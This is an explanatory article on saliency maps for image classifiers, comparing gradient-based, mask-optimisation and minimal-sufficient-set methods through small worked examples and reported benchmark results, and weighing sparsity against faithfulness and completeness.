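# Sparse and faithful saliency maps: showing fewer important pixels without adding new ones

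## What a saliency map is, and what the requirement asks of it

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel of an image, that shows how much each pixel mattered to one output of an image classifier. The classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a deep neural network, that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a score for each of perhaps a thousand classes it has learned, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training, rather than a programmer, produced the rule that leads from pixels to scores, so people use saliency maps to get some idea of which parts of the picture the prediction rested on. They usually view the map as a heat map laid over the photograph. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, still call such maps a widely used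 form of explanation in computer vision.

Many of these maps have speckles all over the image, so a good deal of research goes into making them sparser. A sparser map is easier to read, but it can be wrong, either by leaving out pixels the model used or by marking pixels the model did not use.

### How the scores come about

Most of the many methods for making saliency maps are variations on a few ideas. One of the earliest methods is the raw gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) differentiates the class score with respect to every pixel and keeps the absolute values. A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot.

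Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. They found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies, and good results with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts at a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the real image $x$:

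$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. This late layer still retains information about where things are in the image. Grad-CAM uses the averages of these gradients to weight the layer's feature maps, then sums the weighted maps and drops the negative values. For the networks VGG-16 and AlexNet, this gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the user enlarges to the size of the image.

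Optimised masks are found by searching directly for a mask that leaves few pixels of the image visible while keeping the prediction. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier versions by Fong and colleagues, who learned their masks by blurring parts of the image or replacing them with a constant, with extra terms to keep the mask small and smooth.

These methods can give different maps for the same image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* compares them on a photograph of a dog guarding a book. A network classified the photograph as a greyhound with a probability of 35 per cent. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both highlighted the dog and some odd patches around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. The book may have driven the prediction, or Grad-CAM may have been wrong. We can't tell which, because for an ordinary trained network there is no known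 correct map to compare against.

The speckle raises the same problem. Smilkov and colleagues accepted that scattered, random-looking pixels might really be central to the network's decision, and that one cannot tell in advance. But they suspected that the speckle arises because the derivative fluctuates sharply at very small scales. To illustrate this, they moved an image towards a noisier copy, by too little for a person to see the difference. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot. This is decent evidence that the gradient at one point is a poor summary of the network's behaviour around it, but much weaker evidence that any particular speckle is meaningless.

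The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so the input matters. But the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives the input a score of 1, because it multiplies the change in the input, 2, by the average slope along the path, 1/2. So a map can omit a pixel that the model depends on even before it is made sparse.

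### Sparse, smooth, minimal, faithful

Sparsity is how concentrated the scores are in a few pixels, wherever those pixels lie. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) introduced a measure of it, the largest score divided by the mean score, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) uses the same ratio. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pixels have the same score and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of the total score.

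Smoothness is how little the scores differ between neighbouring pixels. Sunger and colleagues measure it by total variation, which means adding up the absolute differences between each row of the map and the next, and between each column and the next. A low total means a smooth map. In their method sparsity is a hard limit on the number of non-zero pixels and smoothness is a separate penalty, which is a sensible arrangement, because the two can come apart completely. Take a strip of eight pixels with scores that always add up to 8:

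| Scores | Largest score ÷ mean | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 4 0 0 4 0 0 0 | 4 | 16 |

The even strip is as smooth and as far from sparse as a map can be. The other two strips are as sparse as each other, but the one with scattered pixels has twice as much variation.

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of Grad-CAM's grid stands for 256 pixels. Enlarging the grid blends each cell into its neighbours, so even a single high-valued cell becomes a blurred patch of several hundred pixels. To locate objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15 per cent of the maximum, which gave them connected segments that they could draw a box around but that were not at all sparse. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) shows a Grad-CAM map that covers a lot of background.

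Work on retinal photographs shows the opposite case. Sunger and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave a sparse map that was highly fragmented along the blood vessels. Some of that sparsity has little to do with the classifier, since most of such an image is black background, and a pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the gradient is. Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out that, with black stored as 0, such a map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

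A saliency map is minimal if it marks no unnecessary pixels as important. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) measures minimality by how many unnecessary features have a significant score. A map that marks only one pixel is very sparse, but it is not minimal if that pixel is unnecessary.

Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers have measured it in several ways that are not equivalent. They can remove the top-scoring pixels and see how far the prediction falls, or keep only those pixels and see how much of the prediction remains. They can also check whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which is true of Integrated Gradients by construction. None of these tests measures sparsity, and researchers who report both sparsity and faithfulness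 usually report them separately, as *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) does with a Gini coefficient and a pixel-removal test.

### The requirement in set notation

To check which pixels a sparser map has kept, it helps to first define the set of important pixels. A pixel is important if its score reaches a stated cut-off or is in the top k per cent. The choice of cut-off matters because a top-k rule marks the same number of pixels on every image, however concentrated or spread out the scores are. Simonyan and colleagues used such a rule when they took the top 5 per cent of scores as the seed for outlining an object.

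Let R be the reference set, meaning the important pixels of an earlier map, or the pixels the model uses in cases where somebody knows them. Let S be the important pixels of the sparser map. The requirement is

$$|S| < |R| \quad\text{and}\quad S \subseteq R.$$

In words: S is smaller than R, and every pixel in S was already in R. A pixel in S that is not in R is an added pixel. A pixel in R that is not in S is an omitted pixel. Two shares measure how far a map departs from the reference:

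$$\text{added share} = \frac{|S \setminus R|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{omitted share} = \frac{|R \setminus S|}{|R|}.$$

The backslash means the members of the first set that are not in the second. If S is empty, the added share would be 0/0, which is simplest to count as zero.

The numbers of omitted and added pixels are related by $|R \setminus S| = |R| - |S| + |S \setminus R|$. A map smaller than its reference set must therefore omit some reference pixels, though it need not add any, and the only open question about omission is which pixels to leave out. At a fixed size, each added pixel means one more reference pixel is omitted. Bhusal and colleagues illustrate a harmful kind of omission with a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. Its maps were sparser than those of an ordinary network but sometimes lost regions relevant to the structure of the image.

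Some ways of making a map sparse cannot add pixels. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) keeps the two scores of largest magnitude for each input and sets the rest to zero, so every remaining score was already in the original map. Computing the sparser map afresh, with another method, a mask search or a retrained network, can add pixels because those procedures don't restrict the result to R.

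The two halves of the requirement come from separate sources, and no single paper appears to state them as one condition. The preference for a small map comes from work on sparsity. The rule against marking unused pixels is close to an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), which says that a variable's score is always zero if the function does not depend mathematically on that variable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts measures of faithfulness by whether they test for false positives (features marked important that have no significant effect), false negatives, or both, which nearly matches the distinction between added and omitted pixels. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) is closer still to the requirement, because one part of its method is meant to keep every feature responsible for the prediction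 in the chosen subset, and another is meant to remove the features that are not. But it checks one explanation against the model, while the requirement above also covers how a sparser map relates to the earlier map it replaces.

### A model with five pixels

All of this is easier to follow on a model small enough to see through. Let the image have five pixels and let the classifier's output be

$$f = 5x_1 + 0x_2 + 4x_3 + 1x_4 + 0x_5.$$

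Every input pixel has the value 1, so the output is 10. The baseline value, which replaces a removed pixel, is 0. The gradient is (5, 0, 4, 1, 0). Because the model is linear, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives the same map. Integrated Gradients does too, because each pixel moves by 1 along a constant slope. The choice between these methods therefore doesn't affect this example. With a cut-off of 2, the reference set is R = {1, 3}. Pixel 4 falls below the cut-off although the model uses it, a complication that comes with any choice of reference set.

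We can compare some candidates for S. "Output kept" is the model's output when the pixels in S keep their values and all others are set to 0.

| S | Added share | Omitted share | Output kept, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 1/2 | 5 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The maps {1} and {2} each show one pixel out of five, so any measure of sparsity gives them the same value, even though one keeps half of the output and the other keeps none.

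A plain distance between maps could not replace the two shares, because it does not distinguish losing a true weight from gaining a false one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), for example, measures the gap between a model and a simpler stand-in by the squared difference of their gradients. Suppose one stand-in for the five-pixel model drops the weight of 1 on pixel 4, and another adds a weight of 1 to pixel 2, which has no weight in the model. The gap is the same in both cases.

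The last row of the table shows that containment alone is not enough. An empty map is smaller than R and lies inside R, because the empty set lies inside every set, but it is useless. The requirement therefore also needs a test of what S preserves. *DD-CAM* (Khadka and Kacker, 2026) applies a strict test to a network's internal units instead of its pixels: the chosen units must together keep the prediction, and removing any one of them must change it. A test that only measures preserved output cannot replace containment either. The set {1, 2} keeps exactly as much output as {1}, so such a test would not exclude the useless pixel 2.

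What a set of pixels preserves also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which searches for the least image evidence that keeps a chosen output, cautions that its masks are sufficient only together with the composite image used in the search. In the five-pixel model, every pixel has the value 1. If the baseline is changed from 0 to 1, removing a pixel has no effect, so every set in the table keeps the full 10, including the empty set.

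## The case for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction

One view is that a sparser map only needs to preserve the prediction, so any pixel that can be removed without changing the prediction is clutter. The map should show a sufficient set of pixels, one that preserves the prediction when baseline values replace all the others. The set should also be minimal, so that removing any one of its pixels changes the prediction.

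A map of the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction is appealing mainly because anyone can check it. They can keep the marked pixels, replace the rest, and run the network again to see whether it predicts the same class. A gradient map can't be checked this simply, because its scores describe how the output responds to tiny changes in single pixels.

A minimal sufficient set also excludes pixels that have no effect on the model's output. Replacing such a pixel doesn't change the output, so a sufficient set that contains one would still be sufficient without it and is not minimal. If the reference set is every pixel that affects the output, a minimal sufficient set therefore has an added share of zero. This guarantee rules out few pixels for deep networks, because nearly every pixel affects their output a little.

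A small set can also expose a fault that a larger one would hide. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in its photographs. The rulers were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. If the ruler alone is enough for the prediction, a minimal map shows only the ruler, while a map that also marked the skin lesion would make the classifier look sensible.

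### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned this view into a procedure called Sufficient Input Subsets. Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class in question, and let $\tau$ be a threshold fixed in advance. Write $x_S$ for the image in which only the pixels in S keep their values, while every other pixel takes its average value over the data. The procedure looks for a minimal S with $f(x_S) \ge \tau$, as follows:

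1. Start with the whole image. Try replacing each remaining pixel in turn, and replace for good the one whose loss lowers $f$ least. Repeat until no pixels are left, and record the order.
2. Put pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until $f$ reaches $\tau$. These pixels are the first subset.
3. Replace that subset with baseline values and repeat both steps on the other pixels. Stop when the pixels that remain can no longer reach $\tau$.

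The five-pixel model from the previous section, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, shows how this works with a threshold of 5. Backward selection removes pixels 2 and 5 first, since removing them doesn't change the output, then 4, 3 and 1. Putting pixel 1 back gives an output of 5, so the first subset is {1}. The model can still reach 5 without pixel 1, so the second round gives {3, 4}, and neither subset includes pixel 2 or 5.

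Carter and colleagues start with the full image and remove pixels, because some pixels can affect the prediction only in combination. A search that started with no pixels and added them one at a time could miss such a pair.

On a network that rated beer reviews, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, often fell far short of the threshold when limited to the same number of words as the procedure. When they could add words until they reached it, their selections were much larger. This comparison favours the procedure because it searches for the property being scored. A test across 422 DNA datasets is more independent. The procedure's subsets matched the known binding patterns of proteins more closely than the other methods' selections did, but this is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks had learned those patterns.

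The amount of computation is a problem for photographs. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and finding one subset takes about 1.3 billion runs of the network. For larger images, Carter and colleagues (2020) therefore used gradients to rank the pixels and removed many at a time. The resulting sets are still sufficient but can be larger than necessary.

### Why nobody computes the smallest set

Backward selection does not promise the smallest sufficient set, and there is a good reason to settle for less. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest set is hard for networks with ReLU activations. How hard depends on what stands in for the removed pixels:

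| Removed pixels take | The set is sufficient if the prediction holds | Finding a smallest set is |
|---|---|---|
| one fixed baseline | with that baseline | NP-complete |
| any possible values | whatever the values are | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| random values | with at least a stated probability | $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard |

With a fixed baseline, which is the case that matters for most saliency methods, checking a proposed set takes only one run of the network. But finding a set of at most k pixels is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every network and image would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has one.

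If the other pixels can take any values, even checking one set is hard, because it requires ruling out every filling that would change the prediction. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) had already proved the $\Sigma_2^P$ result for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, and showed that checking a single set is co-NP-complete. For a perceptron with one layer, finding the smallest set is easy, because the inputs can be ranked by contribution and taken from the top, as in the five-pixel model.

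The random version asks how often the prediction survives. For binary inputs, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls S a $\delta$-relevant set if

$$P\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \mid y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier, $x$ the input and $y$ a random input that agrees with $x$ on S. Allowing some slack in the size does not help. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for $d$ variables and any $\alpha > 0$. That is a very strong negative result, since returning all $d$ variables already guarantees a factor of $d$.

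These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a general method with a guarantee, but the smallest set may still be easy to find for a typical photograph and trained network.

A set of pixels is 1-minimal if it preserves the prediction but removing any single pixel loses it. Finding such a set takes little computation. This is the sense of "minimal" used above, and a 1-minimal set need not be the smallest. In the five-pixel example, {3, 4} is 1-minimal at a threshold of 5, although {1} also preserves the prediction with only one pixel.

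A 1-minimal set can contain a smaller sufficient set. For example, let $f = 2x_1 - |x_2 - x_3|$, again with values of 1, a baseline of 0 and a threshold of 2. All three pixels together give 2. Removing pixel 2 or pixel 3 gives 1, and removing pixel 1 gives 0, so {1, 2, 3} is 1-minimal. But {1} also gives 2, because pixels 2 and 3 only cancel each other. The backward selection of Carter and colleagues (2018) finds {1} because it keeps removing pixels after the output has fallen below the threshold. A search that stopped when every single removal put the output below the threshold would keep all three. However, Carter and colleagues prove only that their subsets are 1-minimal.

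*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that, for decision trees and several other restricted families of classifier, an algorithm can find locally minimal relevant sets in polynomial time.

### Minimal sets of internal units

DD-CAM, the method of Khadka and Kacker, searches over a network's late internal units instead of pixels, which takes less computation because there are far fewer of them. In a convolutional network, a unit is one feature map of the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together, a unit is one of the 196 patch tokens that enter the final block. Removing a unit means setting it to zero. A set of units is sufficient if the top class stays the same, even if the network's confidence falls a long way.

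The search uses delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it. Suppose there are eight units and only units 2 and 4 matter. The algorithm splits the units into two halves and drops 5 to 8. It can drop neither half of what remains, {1, 2} or {3, 4}, so it tries single units and drops 1. It then starts again on {2, 3, 4} and eventually drops 3. It stops only when removing any one of the remaining units would change the predicted class, which is 1-minimality. In the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of units, but each test runs only the last part of the network.

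For networks that add up the contributions of their last units, such as ResNet-50, Khadka and Kacker use a shortcut that tests each unit once. They say it gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute 2, 3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, so the lead is 1. Removing the first or the second unit would lose the lead, so the shortcut keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 5, so the shortcut removes it. Either of the other two could now be removed as well, but the shortcut doesn't test them again.

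DD-CAM draws the map by weighting each surviving unit by how far the class score drops without it, summing the weighted units and enlarging the result. A minimal set of units doesn't guarantee a minimal set of pixels, because one feature map can cover much of the image. In a transformer, the earlier blocks have also mixed information between patches, so a surviving patch may carry evidence from elsewhere in the image.

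Khadka and Kacker tested eight networks on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They compared DD-CAM with Grad-CAM and six related methods on six measures, averaging the results within each of three groups of networks. DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The table gives two of the measures, and lower is better for both. Average drop is the loss of confidence when the network is given only what the map highlights, and complexity is the total of the normalised map.

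| Networks | Drop, DD-CAM | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, best other method | Complexity, DD-CAM | Complexity, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, additive last layer | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.214 | 0.252 |
| Convolutional, interacting last layers | 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.257 |
| Vision transformers | 0.083 | 0.785 | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.230 |

On convolutional networks, the maps preserve the prediction slightly better than Grad-CAM's, with about 15 per cent less total saliency, but they still highlight far more than a handful of pixels. The gain is larger on transformers, where Grad-CAM does badly. The maps from XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, were sparse but not faithful there. They had the lowest complexity of all, 0.118, but an average drop of 0.861.

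In a separate test on 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped best with boxes that radiologists had drawn. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, DD-CAM scored 0.263 and the next best method scored 0.181, but only 31 per cent of what DD-CAM marked lay inside the boxes. The boxes show where the disease is, which may not be where the network found its evidence, so this test measures usefulness to doctors more than faithfulness.

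### Masks found by optimisation

The other way around the hardness result is to let pixels be partly present. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it by a constant colour, noise or blur. Gradient descent can then adjust all the pixels at once. In what they call the preservation game, the aim is

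$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the masked image, $f_c$ is the score of the class, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the area kept. The area penalty $\lambda$ applies to each additional pixel kept. The opposite "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply.

These two games can give very different regions, which Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. On a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was a small area showing only one seal, including parts of its face and whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90 per cent confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building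 Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, make the same point with a picture of two dogs, where either dog is enough for the label "dog", so the label is still supported when only one is hidden.

Dabkowski and Gal used an objective that rewards recognition from the kept region and penalises recognition from the rest of the image, with further penalties on the mask's area and roughness. Searching for a mask separately for each image took more than 100 steps and gave masks that overfitted, so they trained a second network to produce the mask in one pass, at over 100 images a second.

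With an area penalty, the user must balance mask size against the model's output, and the right balance can differ from image to image. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi removed this choice in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). They fix the area, find the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest output, and repeat for a range of areas. The "extremal" mask is the smallest of these that reaches a stated output level.

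Lim and colleagues argue that small masks are also more stable. They learn one mask on many noisy copies of the image, with a penalty on $\|m\|_1$. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, they derive a lower bound on how far the image can move before the masked image changes class. The bound is proportional to $c/\|m\|_1$, where $c$ is the margin by which the masked image passes the test for its class. A smaller mask therefore raises the bound, unless it loses so much evidence that $c$ shrinks faster than $\|m\|_1$.

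The most recent of these methods is SEAMS, from *What Pixels Are Enough?* It gives every pixel a positive value, scales the values so that their average equals a budget $\alpha$, and cuts off anything above 1. Because the average is fixed, one pixel can gain only at the expense of others, and in practice nearly all values end up close to 0 or 1. The method then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha,$$

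where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and $\tilde{x}$ is a composite that keeps the marked pixels and fills the rest with a mixture of heavy blur and a strongly distorted copy of the same photograph. The distortions change at every step, and the composite also goes through random crops, rotations and colour changes. This makes it harder for the mask to exploit one particular filling.

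The masks are tiny. When SEAMS preserved the class probability of a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, on ten images, the average budget was 1.7 per cent of the image, and with blur in place of the rest the network still gave the class a probability of 0.93. On the insertion test, which reveals pixels from the most important down, SEAMS scored 0.822 on this network, and on the deletion test, which removes them in the same order, it scored 0.257. (High is good for insertion, low for deletion.) The convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny gave 0.775 and 0.258. Those figures had no rival methods beside them, but two further tests did:

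| Test | Network | SEAMS | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important pixels removed first, area under the curve | ViT-B/16 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| Least important pixels removed first, area under the curve | DeiT-III-B/16 | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| ROAD, top 10 per cent kept, class probability in per cent | ViT-B/16 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| ROAD, top 10 per cent kept, class probability in per cent | DeiT-III-B/16 | 76.3 | 58.9 |

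ROAD fills the removed pixels with plausible estimates instead of a constant, so the last two rows are decent evidence that the masks work outside the composite used to produce them. SEAMS's lead over SmoothGrad on a private set of retinal photographs, 65.9 to 62.8, was not statistically significant. Replacing all of a network's learned parameters with random ones produced masks that barely overlapped the originals (0.04, where 1 is identical), so SEAMS is not just tracing edges in the photograph.

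A smaller mask can score worse. Stopping the optimisation after 50 steps instead of 500 raised the ROAD score at 10 per cent from 73.1 to 79.6 on a sample of 100 images. The proposed explanation is that longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, while the test always keeps 10 per cent of the pixels. The sparser mask's lower score therefore has little to do with whether its own pixels suffice. The full 500 steps take about 49 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DAVE, the strongest competing method on ROAD.

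*What Pixels Are Enough?* also warns that the masks "should not be interpreted as importance maps in the classical attribution sense". In a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark one or a few, because the network needs no more to keep its prediction. An unmarked strawberry may still have raised the score, and an image can have several minimal sets. A mask therefore shows one set of pixels that is enough for the prediction, but not necessarily all the pixels the network used.

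### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

The main objection to minimal sets is that people can find them unreadable. Carter and colleagues (2020) ran backward selection on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, the networks needed less than 5 per cent of the pixels to reach 99 per cent confidence. These pixels look like scattered dots to people. Four participants who saw 100 images with only 5 per cent of the pixels left named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ImageNet, one network needed about 9 per cent of the image for 90 per cent confidence, and many of those pixels lay along the borders. For "pizza" the pixels mostly showed the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they showed sky.

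Carter and colleagues reply that the map then shows a fault in the model. They call the fault overinterpretation, which means that the model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. If a network relies on dots, a faithful map has to show them, and a method that prefers tidy shapes would hide the problem. This reply is good as long as the network relies on those dots when it is given the whole photograph.

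The problem is that during the search the network was given only a few dots on a flat background, unlike anything in its training data. Whatever replaces the deleted pixels can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of filling a region with green, which may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". They also show a mask whose nearly invisible changes stopped a network from recognising a tabby cat. Fong and Vedaldi found that unrestricted deletion masks drew swirls along the rim of a cup and, in another image, made sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network was supposed to recognise.

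Carter and colleagues' strongest evidence that the selected pixels matter comes from retraining. A ResNet18 network trained on full CIFAR-10 images reached 95.2 per cent accuracy. New networks trained and tested only on the selected 5 per cent of pixels reached 95.0 per cent, while networks trained and tested on a random 5 per cent reached 51.3 per cent. So the selected pixels carry class information that generalises to new images. But Carter and colleagues used the first network's predicted class to choose the pixels, and that prediction is nearly always right. The arrangement of the pixels may therefore reveal the class regardless of their values, and retraining can't show whether the accuracy comes from the arrangement or the values.

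The same experiments also give reason for doubt. The network trained on full images scored only 10.1 per cent on a random 5 per cent of pixels, no better than guessing, while the retrained networks classified about half of those images correctly. Masking therefore disrupts the original network far more than the loss of information alone would. In addition, when one ResNet18 found a set of pixels that it classified with 94.8 per cent accuracy, a second ResNet18 trained the same way from a different starting point reached only 25.8 per cent on them. Searching for such pixels may therefore reveal quirks in how one network responds to strange images.

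Fong and Vedaldi take this second reading. They want to describe a network under normal conditions, so they shift the mask by small random amounts, penalise roughness and enlarge the mask from a coarse grid. These constraints suppress the swirls, but they would also suppress scattered pixels that the network uses, and a smooth patch can include pixels that the network doesn't need. Carter and colleagues avoid such constraints for this reason.

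The reply therefore supports only a limited claim. If a network gives "traffic light" 90 per cent on a patch of sky and a grey background, that is a fact about the network, and it should worry anyone who might use it on damaged or unusual images. It doesn't show that the sky produced the prediction on the original photograph. Showing that would take more evidence, such as the same pixels remaining sufficient under several natural-looking fillings, or a test on a network trained to handle missing pixels. Carter and colleagues tried a mild version of such training by blanking a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. The sufficient sets grew, and ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent. They take this as a partial cure for overinterpretation, but the sets would also have grown if some were originally small only because the network hadn't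 been trained on blank pixels.

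## The case for showing everything the model uses

On this view, a saliency map is a description of the model, so it should be sparse only if the model uses few pixels. If a network relies on thousands of scattered pixels, a map that leaves some of them out is wrong, however easy it is to read.

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 10. A hundred pixels on the dog's face contribute 0.04 each, for a total of 4. Ten thousand pixels scattered over the rest of the photograph contribute 0.0006 each, for a total of 6. A map of the top hundred pixels shows only the face, because each face pixel contributes far more than any other single pixel. A reader would conclude from this map that the classifier recognises dogs mainly by their faces, when most of the score comes from the rest of the photograph.

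A minimal sufficient set can also leave out evidence against the prediction. For example, $f = 5x_1 - 3x_2$ is 2 when both pixels are 1. With a baseline of 0 and a threshold of 2, pixel 1 alone gives 5, so the minimal set is {1}. This set omits pixel 2, even though pixel 2 lowers the score by 3 and explains why it is so low.

### Completeness

The usual way to make this demand precise is completeness, which Integrated Gradients has by construction. If $\phi_j$ is the score of pixel $j$ and $x'$ is the baseline image, a map is complete when

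$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the five-pixel model, $f = 5x_1 + 4x_3 + x_4$, the output is 10 and the baseline output is 0, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 10. The map (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) meets this requirement. Dropping pixels 3 and 4 to make it sparser gives (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which leaves 5 of the 10 unaccounted for. Dropping only pixel 4, which was already below the cut-off, still leaves 1 unaccounted for. Setting nonzero scores to zero therefore violates completeness unless the dropped scores add up to zero or the remaining scores change to make up the difference.

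The second exception is a big one. The map (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) is complete and very sparse, but it gives scores of zero to two pixels that the model uses. The flat map (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) is also complete, although it gives positive scores to two pixels that the model doesn't use. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, object to completeness because rescaling can make even a flat map complete. Completeness also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the output doesn't change, so a map of zeros is complete.

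Their remedy is to apply the same demand to parts of the image. They show the network many copies of the image in which random patches are black, and adjust the scores until the visible ones add up to the network's response. Let $m$ be a mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, $|m|$ the number of visible pixels, $r(x^m)$ the change in output from an all-black image, and $a_i$ the score of pixel $i$. For a set of masks $M$, the method minimises

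$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\Big(r(x^m) - \sum_i m_i a_i\Big)^2,$$

plus penalties on large scores and on roughness. In the five-pixel model, revealing pixel 3 alone gives a response of 4, so its score should be 4. Revealing pixel 2 alone gives 0. Without the penalties, only (5, 0, 4, 1, 0) satisfies every mask.

In a real network, different masks often require conflicting scores. Suppose the output for the earlier picture of two dogs is 1 whenever at least one dog is visible. Each dog should then score 1, but the two together should also score 1, which is impossible. If we treat each dog as a single pixel and use just these three masks, the formula gives each dog 0.75. The scores add up to 1.5, so the map isn't complete, but it shows both dogs. A complete map could give the whole score to one of them.

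On 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the convolutional network DenseNet-201, Haddad and colleagues got these results:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft local completeness | 60.5 | 9.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.1 | 11.2 |

Grad-CAM has no completeness guarantee, yet it did far better than Integrated Gradients on insertion, so completeness alone does not reliably predict results on these tests. The new method leads partly because it fits its saliency scores to the model's responses to masked images, which both tests also measure.

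Other researchers still treat completeness as essential. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) call one version of it critical to faithfulness. This version also counts contributions from constants added at the network's internal units. Convolutional networks satisfy it naturally but transformers don't, so they prune and rescale the gradient's backward paths through a transformer without changing its predictions.

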